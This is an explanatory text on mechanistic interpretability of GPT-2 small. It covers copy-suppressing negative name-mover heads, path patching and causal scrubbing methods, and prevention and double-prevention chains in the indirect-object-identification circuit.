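Most of the head's benefit comes from its direct effect on the logits. McDougall and colleagues measured this with the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The intact model's loss is about 3.03. Replacing 10.7's direct contribution to the logits raised the loss by 0.0102, while replacing only its contribution through later components raised it by 0.0016. Up to half of that smaller effect runs through the other negative name mover, 11.10.

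### The evidence in the weights

In sampled text, head 10.7 often suppresses copied words. To test whether it would do so for words outside the sample, McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights what the head would do with every token in the vocabulary. They represented each token by the output of the model's first MLP for that token alone, because later layers rely on this more than on the raw embedding.

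For the output-value part, they computed

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_E$ holds the embeddings of all tokens and $W_U$ their unembedding vectors. The result is a table with a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens. The column for "love" lists how much the head would change every logit if it attended only to "love", and the entry on the diagonal is the change in the logit of "love" itself. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. For 98.86%, it was in the most negative 5%.

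The 84.70% figure is a share of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues also checked real text, using pairs of positions where the head put more than 10% of its attention on an earlier token. That token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of the pairs.

The exceptions in the vocabulary include many function words, such as "of", "the" and "in". In 42% of the pairs from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a word along with its variants.

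For the query-key part, they computed the corresponding table

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Each row represents a model predicting only one token, so the query comes solely from that token's unembedding vector. The entries in the row are the attention scores that every possible token in the context would receive. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens. If the model predicts only "love", for example, a diagonal maximum means that an earlier "love" would receive a higher attention score than any other token. The figure doesn't mean that the head attends to the predicted word 95.72% of the time.

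The head responds specifically to what the model is about to predict. GPT-2 small embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so the head might have been attending to any token that resembles the one at its own position. McDougall and colleagues tested this by repeating the calculation with queries that represented the current token instead of a prediction, and the diagonal entries ranked much lower.

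### How much of the head this explains

The two tables describe idealised inputs. To measure how much of the head's real effect they capture, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token in the context. The ablation restricts this sum in two ways:

- It keeps the vectors only for the 5% of context tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, and replaces the others with averages.
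- From each remaining vector, it keeps only the part that points against the unembedding vector of the token it came from.

They then compared the model's output probabilities under this ablation with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The share of the head's effect that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{mean}}},$$

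where $\bar{D}_{\text{CS}}$ is the average divergence under the ablation and $\bar{D}_{\text{mean}}$ is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect gives way to an average. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the tokens preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the direction preserved 81.1%, so most of what the ablation loses is in directions other than that of the attended token. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, the full ablation preserved 88.1%.

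The percentage depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues used the loss instead, the ablation preserved 82% of the head's average benefit but only 45% of the absolute changes in loss. The two figures differ because the head worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it, and errors in opposite directions cancel in the average benefit but not in the absolute changes.

The ablation also gives fairly high scores to heads that do something else. Head 10.7 scored highest in layers 9 to 11, but the same kinds of restriction preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads. The 76.9% is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role, but it doesn't mean that three quarters of the head has been explained, because many other heads also score well above zero. McDougall and colleagues also say that they can't predict exactly when the head will suppress a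 word or by how much.

### How the negative heads choose a name

Negative name movers also depend on query composition, because they compute their queries from a residual stream that already contains the output of earlier name movers. Head 10.7 can respond only to name movers 9.6 and 9.9, because 10.0 is in the same layer and heads in one layer don't read each other's output.

In an earlier version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used IOI sentences to test this dependence. They replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with the input from prompts containing three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference in attention of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. So the name movers cause the negative heads to attend more to "Mary". If the name movers stop writing "Mary", the negative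 heads subtract less from its logit. This smaller subtraction accounted for 39% of the self-repair in one experiment by McDougall and colleagues.

Both kinds of prevention therefore use attention, and in both an earlier head can affect a later head's query. But the negative effect of an S-inhibition head occurs in another head's attention scores, while that of a negative name mover occurs in the logits.

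How head 10.7 chooses its target is less well understood than what it writes. According to the three steps, its query should depend mainly on how strongly the model predicts a word, which is measured by the part of the residual stream along that word's unembedding vector. But on IOI sentences, the rest of what the name movers write mattered slightly more. McDougall and colleagues don't know what this other part represents.

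They also recalculated the head's attention on ordinary text using only the unembedding direction of each word in the context. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect, by the same KL-divergence measure. When they included related words and fitted a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary, the figure rose to 61%. Many of the remaining failures involved capitalised words, which suggests the calculation missed words that the head correctly suppressed, rather than that the head has an entirely different second function.

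### Why such heads might form

Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces negative name movers, which counteract the rest of the model, because they help the model hedge. The loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising the probability of a word from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only 0.009 if the word is right. If it is wrong and the correct word held all the remaining probability, the loss rises by 2.3. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the model is right more than 99.6% of the time.

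Measurements on ordinary text fit this idea. Most attention heads make the output distribution more concentrated, but 10.7 makes it more spread out. McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident overall, and removing the direct effect of 10.7 made it underconfident instead. But a head that formed for some other reason could have the same effect on calibration by lowering predictions the model already favours.

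Heads 11.10 and 8.10 also stood out in these measurements. Head 8.10 is one of the S-inhibition heads, so the same head can work through the name movers' attention on IOI sentences and act as a negative head on other text. These role names describe only what a head does on particular text.

Another proposal is that negative heads correct naive copying. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early in training a model could reduce its loss by copying them. Later heads could then learn to cancel the copying where it wrongly predicts a repeat, as in "love and love". This explanation is the closest to what head 10.7 does. It also fits the head's weak suppression of function words, because an earlier "the" is little help in predicting another one, so there would be little naive copying to correct.

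McDougall and colleagues add evidence from repeated sequences of random tokens, where induction heads predict that the sequence will continue as it did before, and head 10.7 lowers the logit of the predicted token. Head 10.7 scored highest of all heads in GPT-2 small both on this measure and on suppressing IO in the IOI task. Random tokens have no grammar and no givers or receivers, so the two tasks have copying in common.

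The last proposal involves tied embeddings, where a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A token's embedding stays in the residual stream at its own position, and with tied embeddings it also points in the direction that raises that token's logit. The model therefore has a built-in tendency to predict that the current token will repeat immediately, which negative heads could cancel. McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in models with tied embeddings, but weaker ones also exist in the Pythia models, which don't have tied embeddings. Tying therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it might make the heads stronger.

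The function words don't help to choose between these proposals. Their unembedding vectors are shorter than average in GPT-2 small, so the model may predict them less confidently, and tied embeddings would bias it less toward repeating them. Under all three explanations, head 10.7 would therefore suppress these words less.

Saved copies of a model from different stages of training would be more informative. McDougall and colleagues suggest checking whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying heads, which would support the explanation that negative heads correct naive copying. If negative heads begin by attending to the current token, that would support the tied-embeddings explanation. Under the hedging explanation, the head should help most where the model was about to make a very confident mistake. Even then, a head's main use in the finished model could differ from the reason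 it first formed, since later training can change what a head does.

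## How does path patching tell the two apart?

S-inhibition heads and negative name movers both write into the residual stream at END, and replacing the output of any of these heads can change the logit difference. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find out how each head affects the model's output. It refines a simpler method, activation patching, by measuring the effect of one route through the network at a time.

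In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace a head's output with its output on another prompt, and let the later layers compute as usual. The resulting change in the logits is the head's total effect. Part of it may come from what the head writes along the names' unembedding vectors, and part from later heads that read the changed residual stream and behave differently. The total doesn't show how large each part is. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeats the IOI analysis on the larger GPT-2 medium and uses path patching for this reason.

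The made-up circuit from the earlier examples has the same problem if it contains both the S-inhibition head and the subtracting head. After inhibition, the name mover adds 6.7 points to Mary's logit and 0.9 to John's. The subtracting head then takes 4.8 from John's logit, leaving it at −3.9, so the logit difference is 10.6. Activation patching the S-inhibition head lowers this difference by 5.8, and patching the subtracting head lowers it by 4.8. The drops are similar in size even though the S-inhibition head acts only through attention and the subtracting head acts only on the logits.

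The size of a total effect can also be misleading. *Detection Without Suppression* reports ablations of whole heads in Pythia-160M, another small language model. In these ablations, the S-inhibition heads contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers. If these S-inhibition heads work as they do in GPT-2 small, most of their contribution passes through the heads that copy names. The name movers may have scored lower because other heads can take over the copying when a name mover is ablated.

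### Separating the routes

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, put the method in a general form. Take a simplified network with only two components, where $f_0$ is an S-inhibition head and $f_1$ is a name mover. Each adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream is

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

The input $x$ appears four times in this formula, once for each path from the input to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own label:

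$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

If all four inputs are the same prompt, this is the ordinary network. The path through $x_1$ runs from the S-inhibition head straight to the output, and the path through $x_3$ goes from that head through the name mover. Activation patching puts the other prompt into both $x_1$ and $x_3$, while path patching puts it into only one of them. Changing $x_1$ alone measures the head's direct effect on the logits, and changing $x_3$ alone measures its effect through the name mover.

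Changing only the input to the name mover's query, and not the inputs to its keys and values, narrows the second measurement further, to the route that attention-level inhibition takes.

### The four forward passes

In a network like this one, each added component doubles the number of paths, so making a copy for each path would soon become impractical. Wang and colleagues need only four forward passes, or runs of the model, for a given sender (the head under test) and set of receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream vector, from which the model computes the logits.

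1. Run the model on the comparison prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original prompt again with the sender's output from pass 1. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from pass 2, but recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation. Save the value that each receiver would now have.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, setting the receivers to the values saved in pass 3. Recompute everything that comes after them, and compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified model.

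Freezing the other heads in pass 3 separates the routes. If they were not frozen, a new output from an S-inhibition head would change the name movers' attention, and the name movers' new outputs would also reach the final residual stream. With them frozen, only the sender's change and the response of any MLPs along the way can reach the receiver.

Leaving aside the MLPs and changes in layer normalisation, both kinds of measurement start from the same vector, $\Delta h = h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{orig}}$, the difference between the sender's outputs on the two prompts. On the direct path to the logits, the logit difference changes by

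$$\Delta(\ell_{IO} - \ell_S) \approx \frac{(u_{IO} - u_S) \cdot \Delta h}{s},$$

where $u_{IO}$ and $u_S$ are the two names' unembedding vectors and $s$ is the scale of the final layer normalisation. On the path to a name mover's query, the attention score at position $j$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta h^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j.$$

A head can strongly affect one of these quantities without affecting the other, because the unembedding and the name mover's query-key matrix can read different directions in the residual stream.

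When the receiver is the final residual stream, pass 4 only has to apply the last normalisation and the unembedding. When the receivers are the name movers' queries, pass 4 also recomputes the name movers' attention and outputs, along with any later heads those outputs affect. A query experiment therefore restricts the route from the sender to the queries but includes every route from there to the logits.

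### Why the comparison prompts use three names

For each original prompt, Wang and colleagues made a comparison prompt from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar and token positions stay the same, but "Mary" and "John" don't appear and no name occurs twice. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

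On such a prompt, a name mover copies "Anna" or another new name. Inserting its output into the original run therefore adds little to the logit of either "Mary" or "John", and the logit difference falls by roughly the amount the head contributed before. Because the prompt repeats no name, an S-inhibition head's inserted output should contain neither the token signal nor the position signal for "John".

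The choice of comparison prompt can greatly change the result. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the method with two prompts that have the same names but different givers. With that pair, a name mover's inserted output would favour the other name instead of neither, so its direct effect would be about twice as large.

In the activation patching experiments on the token and position signals, replacing the same four S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 1.1 to 6.7, depending on the prompts.

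Path patching can't detect the effect of anything the two prompts have in common. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small continues with a number in 88.1% of cases. Adding noise to the number in the input to head 5.6 lowered this share to 82.5%, but substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen, which is true of both prompts in the second comparison. Similarly, comparing IOI prompts with three-name prompts can't find heads that only detect that a name should come next.

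### The two experiments on GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues first patched the path from each head at END to the final residual stream, one head at a time. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects but don't list them.

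The S-inhibition heads were not among the heads that stood out. But inserting their outputs with both signals inverted made the model prefer "John", so most of their effect must pass through later heads.

Wang and colleagues next looked for that route, using the name movers' queries as the receivers. They chose the queries because the values seemed only to carry the copied name, and the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to reflect the repetition. Replacing heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 on the path to the queries significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four at once produced the shift in the name movers' attention from "Mary" to S1 mentioned earlier.

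This shift in attention is more direct evidence than the drop in the logit difference, because the drop also includes the responses of later heads, such as weaker suppression by head 10.7.

The layer order rules out the same route for the negative name movers without an experiment. Neither is in an earlier layer than any name mover, so neither can affect a name mover's query.

Merullo and colleagues followed the same steps in GPT-2 medium. They found name movers by path patching to the logits, and inhibition heads by path patching to the name movers' queries. The most important head on the direct path was 19.1, which attends to S2 and lowers the subject's logit. Replacing this head lowers the logit difference, just as replacing a name mover does, so we have to measure each name's logit separately to tell whether a head on the direct path adds to "Mary" or subtracts from "John".

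### The signature of each mechanism

The two mechanisms should give different results in four measurements. The table shows what happens when researchers replace a head's output with its output on a three-name prompt, assuming that both heads act against S, the subject.

| Measurement | Attention-level inhibitor | Logit-level suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement on the direct path to the logits | Little change | S's logit rises |
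| Replacement on the path to the name movers' queries | Name movers attend more to S, and the logit difference falls | Little or no change |
| Replacement on all paths, with later heads' attention weights frozen | Little change | S's logit rises, as on the direct path |
| Each name's logit after replacement on all paths | S rises and IO falls | S rises and IO stays about the same |

For a suppressor that acts on IO, as 10.7 does, the two names trade places and the logit difference rises.

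The third measurement is a useful check because it doesn't require knowing the receiver heads in advance. Later heads recompute their values but keep their original attention weights. If the head's effect disappears, that effect depended on changes in attention somewhere downstream.

We can now patch the toy circuit that contains both heads. We assume that each replacement completely removes the head's influence on the two names, and that the subtracting head's attention doesn't depend on the S-inhibition head.

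| Run | IO | S | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 6.7 | −3.9 | 10.6 |
| S-inhibition head, path to logits | 6.7 | −3.9 | 10.6 |
| S-inhibition head, path to query | 4.2 | −0.6 | 4.8 |
| S-inhibition head, all paths, attention frozen | 6.7 | −3.9 | 10.6 |
| Subtracting head, path to logits | 6.7 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Subtracting head, path to query | 6.7 | −3.9 | 10.6 |
| Subtracting head, all paths, attention frozen | 6.7 | 0.9 | 5.8 |

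Activation patching found drops of 5.8 and 4.8, and path patching shows that they occur along different paths. Replacing the S-inhibition head on the path to the query both lowers Mary's logit and raises John's, while replacing the subtracting head does not change Mary's logit.

In a real model, a change in Mary's logit is meaningful only relative to other words' logits, such as the average over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Mary's logit may also fall too little to notice if "John" would have received little attention without the inhibition. In that case, the shift in the name movers' attention is better evidence.

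### Heads that use both routes

Some heads act through both paths. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers and repeated the first experiment, the S-inhibition heads were among those that directly increased the logit difference. With the name movers gone, this increase can't come from the S-inhibition heads' usual effect on the name movers' queries.

The S-inhibition heads are in earlier layers than the name movers, so the knockout can't have changed what the S-inhibition heads write. Their direct effect may therefore have existed before the knockout but been too small to notice beside the name movers' effect. Wang and colleagues report that the heads that became the main contributors had already slightly increased the logit difference before the knockout. The MLPs after the S-inhibition heads may also have responded differently once the name movers were gone, or the final normalisation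 may have enlarged the heads' contribution.

The clearest mixed case in GPT-2 small is head 8.10, the S-inhibition head that acts as a negative head on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found that 8.10 had a larger direct effect on the model's loss than the other heads in the first nine layers, whose direct effects were small.

Head 12.3, an inhibition head in GPT-2 medium, also has some direct effect on the logits. This complicated an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues made the inhibition heads attend to wrong answers in a second task, about the colours of objects. The model's accuracy rose, but 12.3 could have caused the improvement by lowering the wrong answers' logits directly. Merullo and colleagues therefore also measured the name movers' attention to the wrong answers. It fell, as expected if the inhibition heads also worked through attention.

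"Attention-level" and "logit-level" describe paths rather than whole heads, because one head can act along several paths. Head 10.7, for example, mainly acts on the logits, but it also changes how much head 11.10 suppresses, because 11.10 reads a residual stream in which 10.7 has already lowered a prediction.

### What a direct path includes

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a direct path avoids other attention heads but can pass through MLPs. A head in layer 7 has five MLPs between it and the logits, and its output can pass through or around each one, so there are 32 possible routes. Head 10.7 has only four. A direct effect on the logits could therefore come from an MLP that lowers the "John" logit in response to the head's output. Freezing the MLPs as well as the attention heads in pass 3 would rule this out.

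Knocking out any single MLP after the first had little effect on the task, so none of them seems essential on its own. But knocking out all of them together made the model fail, so a group of MLPs could still be involved in an effect that looks direct.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) presents a method that patches one complete path at a time, whereas earlier methods patch a set of paths that share some connections. On the IOI task, the new method recovered the circuit reported in earlier work. This is some evidence that the main results don't depend on grouping the paths.

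Layer normalisation causes a smaller ambiguity. Pass 3 recomputes it, so part of a measured effect can come from a change in the final scale $s$. If the scale shrank by 2%, for example, the logit difference would rise from 3.56 to 3.63. That is about the 2% threshold Wang and colleagues used to select backup name movers, but it's too small to explain the large effects of the main heads. McDougall and colleagues avoided the problem in one of their later experiments by freezing the scale at its original value.

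The choice of receivers also matters. The S-inhibition heads got their name from an experiment with the name movers' queries as receivers. They also feed the queries of the negative name movers, where reducing attention to a name raises that name's logit instead of lowering it. Using both sets of queries as receivers would combine the two effects, and one could partly cancel the other.

Averaging over prompts can hide effects too. If replacing a head raised the logit difference on half of the prompts and lowered it equally on the other half, the head would seem to do nothing. The averages are also of little use for explaining the model's errors, because it answers nearly all IOI prompts correctly. The effects of separate paths need not add up to the head's total effect, because the softmax and the MLPs make the effect of one change depend on others.

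### How much the chosen paths explain

Finding the paths with large effects doesn't guarantee that they account for the whole behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore use path patching in the opposite direction. They keep the original prompt on all the paths that an explanation calls important, put the comparison prompt on all the others, and measure how far the output moves. If the explanation is complete, the output shouldn't change. Their measure is

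$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big]},$$

where $x_r$ is the original prompt, $x_c$ the comparison prompt, $G$ the full model, $G_H$ the model with the comparison prompt on the supposedly unimportant paths, and $\delta$ a measure of the distance between two outputs. The denominator is the change that results from replacing the prompt on every path.

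In a two-layer model without MLPs, the simplest explanation of induction heads scored 28.2% on this test. It assumes that the heads rely only on the current token and the one before it. Adding paths from a few more nearby tokens, and paths for a second copying behaviour in one head, raised the score to 73.5%. A high score means only that the chosen paths are sufficient for most of the behaviour on the tested prompts. If several heads do the same job, an explanation can leave some of them out and still score well.

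Variengien, a co-author of the 2022 study, tested the IOI circuit with a related method called causal scrubbing. This method allowed all paths from the embeddings into certain inputs, such as the queries of the S-inhibition heads, but inside the circuit it kept only the direct interactions between heads. The average logit difference was 0.83, or 22% of the original, with a spread of ±2.13.

Wang and colleagues had replaced the other heads with averages and found that the 26 heads kept 87%, but their test left every connection among the 26 in place. The lower figure suggests that the circuit includes most of the important heads but lists only some of the paths between them. Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is still one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, although many other paths matter and have no short description.

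## What chains of prevention and double prevention do they form?

Path patching finds the routes along which a head affects the output. Each route is a chain of steps, drawn as arrows in the diagrams below. A plus sign on an arrow means that increasing one quantity raises the next, and a minus sign means that increasing it lowers the next. Multiplying the signs gives the sign of the whole chain. A chain with one minus is a prevention, and a chain with two can be a double prevention.

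In the table, $I$ is the signal from the S-inhibition heads, $A_S$ and $A_{IO}$ are a name mover's attention weights, and $N$ is what the name movers write. $D_h$ is the amount that negative head $h$ subtracts, $r_T$ is how strongly the model predicts a token $T$ at the input to layer 11, and $\ell$ is a final logit.

| Chain | Steps | Type | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | $I \xrightarrow{-} A_S \xrightarrow{+} \ell_S$ | Prevention | Wang and colleagues state it |
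| Release | $I \xrightarrow{-} A_S \xrightarrow{-} A_{IO} \xrightarrow{+} \ell_{IO}$ | Double prevention | Reconstruction from the softmax formula |
| Rebound | $N \xrightarrow{+} D_{10.7} \xrightarrow{-} \ell_{IO}$, beside $N \xrightarrow{+} \ell_{IO}$ | A cause that sets off its own partial prevention | McDougall and colleagues state it |
| Sparing | $D_{10.7} \xrightarrow{-} r_T \xrightarrow{+} D_{11.10} \xrightarrow{-} \ell_T$ | Double prevention | McDougall and colleagues state the mechanism and call it self-repair; "double prevention" is a reconstruction |

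### Releasing attention for "Mary"

In the inhibition chain, if the S-inhibition heads had written nothing about the repeated name, "John", the name movers would have attended to it more and raised its logit further. Wang and colleagues confirmed the change in attention with an experiment on the name movers' queries, and their copying test supports the step from attention to the logit.

The release chain starts from the same output of the S-inhibition heads but ends at "Mary". The heads keep a name mover's attention off "John", which leaves more of it for "Mary". In the earlier worked example, this raised the name mover's contribution to Mary's logit from 4.2 to 6.7.

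The matching counterfactual, that Mary's logit would have been lower without the S-inhibition heads, is too weak a test of double prevention because it would also be true if the heads raised Mary's attention score directly. A stricter test excludes both mentions of "John" from the softmax and then switches the S-inhibition signal on and off. If the signal only lowers the score at S, switching it has no effect, and Mary's weight in the worked example stays at 0.73. If the signal raises Mary's score from 2 to 4, switching it on increases her weight from 0.73 to 0.95.

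The arrow from $A_S$ to $A_{IO}$ is a shorthand, because a name mover doesn't compute one weight from another. It computes both from the scores. Writing $a_j$ for the score at position $j$ and $Z$ for the sum of all the exponentials, the full chain is

$$I \xrightarrow{-} a_S \xrightarrow{+} Z \xrightarrow{-} A_{IO} \xrightarrow{+} \ell_{IO}, \qquad Z = \sum_m e^{a_m}, \qquad A_{IO} = \frac{e^{a_{IO}}}{Z}.$$

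An experiment that lowers an attention weight after the softmax, without rescaling the others, would miss the release chain even in a model that depends on it. For example, if a researcher lowers the weight on "John" from 0.42 to 0.09 this way, John's logit falls but Mary's stays the same, because $Z$ has already been computed. Lowering John's score before the softmax produces the full release.

### Inhibiting one position or exciting all the others

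There is an objection to describing any of this as inhibition. Adding the same constant $c$ to every attention score leaves the weights unchanged, because the factor $e^c$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{a_j + c}}{\sum_m e^{a_m + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{a_j}}{e^c \sum_m e^{a_m}} = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}.$$

Lowering the score at S by 2 therefore has the same downstream effect as raising the score everywhere else by 2. Under the second description, the S-inhibition heads excite every word other than S, including "Mary", so the release chain no longer begins with a minus. The chain's overall sign is positive under both descriptions, but the number of preventions in it depends on which one we choose.

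The worked example shows how much of the objection holds:

| Change to the scores | Scores (IO, S, rest) | Weights (IO, S, rest) | IO weight ÷ rest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 2.7 |
| S falls by 2 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 2.7 |
| IO and the rest rise by 2 | 4, 2, 3 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 2.7 |
| Only IO rises by 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 20 |

No experiment can distinguish lowering S from raising everything else. But exciting "Mary" alone is different, because it raises Mary's weight relative to words such as "store", while inhibiting "John" leaves that ratio unchanged. If we take the rest of the sentence as the fixed reference, "the heads inhibit S" becomes a claim that could be false. This choice of reference is a convention, though a sensible one, since it avoids describing a change at one word as a change at all the others.

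One reply to the objection is that the S-inhibition heads transmit the repeated name and its position, which both describe S rather than IO. A signal that excited "Mary" in particular would need some information that identifies "Mary".

The reply works well for the name signal but less well for the position signal. The token "John" identifies the positions that hold "John", and a query that carries it can match "Mary" and "Susan" equally well. In a sentence with two names, however, "the repeated name came first" and "the other name came second" are the same information, so a position signal for S is also a position signal for IO. Franco and colleagues found a match between name mover 9.9's query and the second name of a pair, which suggests that the model sometimes uses the position signal to find IO. Going by the coefficients in Wang and colleagues' formula, position accounts for about 70%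 of the two signals' combined effect, so the reply supports inhibition for only about 30% and leaves the rest open.

A sentence with three names, such as "When Mary, Anna and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", would help test how the S-inhibition heads shift attention. If they only lower the attention score at "John", the weights on "Mary" and "Anna" should grow by the same factor. If they direct the name movers to a particular position in the list, one of these weights should grow by a larger factor than the other.

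### The same objection for logits

The last step of the model is also a softmax, so the objection applies equally to logit-level suppression. Subtracting 4.8 from John's logit has the same effect on the probabilities as adding 4.8 to each of the roughly 50,000 other logits. In practice, researchers rely on being able to change a model's internals without changing its output probabilities. McDougall and colleagues ran their experiments on a version of GPT-2 small with weights rewritten in a way that changes its internal components but not its output probabilities.

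The objection doesn't undermine their main evidence for copy suppression. They ranked each token's own entry against all the others in its column of the output-value table, and adding a constant to the whole column doesn't change the ranking. Loss and KL divergence depend only on probabilities, so a constant doesn't affect them either. The sign of a single entry is weaker evidence, because adding a constant can turn a small negative number into a positive one.

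The final softmax adds a second double prevention. A high logit for "John" would take probability from "Mary", so lowering John's logit raises Mary's probability. Suppose all the other words together count as much as a single word with a logit of 5. With both names at 4.2, "Mary" has a probability of 24%. If a subtracting head lowers only John's logit, to 0.9, the probability of "Mary" rises to 31%. If attention-level inhibition lowers John's logit to the same 0.9 and raises Mary's to 6.7, it rises to 84%. Attention-level inhibition has the larger effect because it reduces competition from "John" inside the name mover as well as at the output, while subtraction reduces it only at the output.

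### A copy that triggers its own suppression

In the rebound chain, the name movers raise Mary's logit and also cause head 10.7 to lower it. If the name movers had written nothing about "Mary" into the final residual stream, Mary's logit would have been lower. If they had written to the final stream as usual but their output had not reached head 10.7's query, 10.7 would have attended less to "Mary" and Mary's logit would have been higher.

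Besides cutting the link between the name movers and the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues tested it in several other ways. In one test, they split the difference between head 10.7's attention scores for "Mary" and the first "John" into contributions from every earlier component. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contributed the most on the query side.

In another experiment, the researchers copied the residual stream just before a negative head, added name mover 9.9's output at different scales, and computed the head's query from the result. The head's attention score for "Mary" rose as they added more of 9.9's output. It also rose when they added only the component along Mary's unembedding vector, so a stronger prediction of "Mary" is enough to increase the attention.

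McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in the model's weights. For each of 141 names, they computed how strongly a later head would attend to that name after a name mover had copied it, and ranked the result against the other names. Negative heads attend more to the copied name, while backup name movers attend less to it, so removing the name mover would increase the backups' attention to that name.

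The rebound makes a name mover's total effect smaller than its direct effect. Suppose the name mover adds 6.7 points to Mary's logit, and the suppressing head then attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.3 and subtracts 2.4. Without the name mover, suppose this weight falls to 0.1 and the head subtracts only 0.8. Mary's logit is then 4.3 with the name mover and −0.8 without it. The name mover's direct effect is 6.7, but its total effect is only 5.1 because it causes 1.6 points of additional suppression.

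The chain through head 10.7 has only one negative link, so it isn't a double prevention. It resembles a thermostat, where heat triggers a process that limits further heating. But head 10.7 acts only once for each predicted word, so it can't keep adjusting until the prediction reaches a target.

### Sparing a second suppression

Head 10.7 acts before head 11.10. When 10.7 directly lowers a word's logit, 11.10 has less to suppress, so 10.7 also partly prevents 11.10 from lowering that logit further.

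Suppose a copied word has a logit of 8, head 10.7 subtracts 3, and head 11.10 then subtracts 30% of the logit that remains.

| Run | 10.7 subtracts | 11.10 subtracts | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 10.7 reaches the output but not 11.10 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10.7 removed | 0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

Head 10.7 has a direct effect of −3 and an effect of +0.9 through head 11.10, for a total of −2.1. The middle row tests the sparing chain with a counterfactual where 11.10 doesn't receive 10.7's output. In that case, 11.10 responds to the full prediction and suppresses the word too much.

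McDougall and colleagues ran a version of this test on ordinary text. Replacing 10.7's contribution through later components had raised the loss by 0.0016. When they repeated the experiment with the connection from 10.7 to 11.10 intact, the loss rose by only about half as much. So up to half of the original increase came from 11.10 not receiving 10.7's output, as the sparing chain predicts.

The KL divergence hardly changed between the two runs, which surprised McDougall and colleagues. Restoring the connection therefore improved the prediction of the actual next word but did not bring the model's overall predictions much closer to the original ones. If excessive suppression by head 11.10 were the main disturbance, the KL divergence should have fallen too.

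The two results may still be compatible. McDougall and colleagues point out elsewhere that when the correct word has a very small probability, a change in its logit can affect the loss but leave the KL divergence almost unchanged. If 10.7 has already reduced a word's probability to 1% and 11.10 halves it, only half a percentage point of probability moves, but the loss rises by 0.69 whenever that word is correct. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened. A more direct test would record 11.10's attention to the copied word and that word's logit, both with and without 10.7's input.

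The effect is also small, about 8% of the loss increase that comes from replacing 10.7's direct contribution.

McDougall and colleagues call this mechanism self-repair, because when 10.7 is removed, 11.10 suppresses more and compensates for part of the loss. Double prevention describes the same dependence when 10.7 is present and limits 11.10's suppression.

### Dependence and production

A name mover copies "Mary" into the prediction, so we would naturally call it a cause of that output. Whether an S-inhibition head is also a cause depends on whether we count double prevention as causation.

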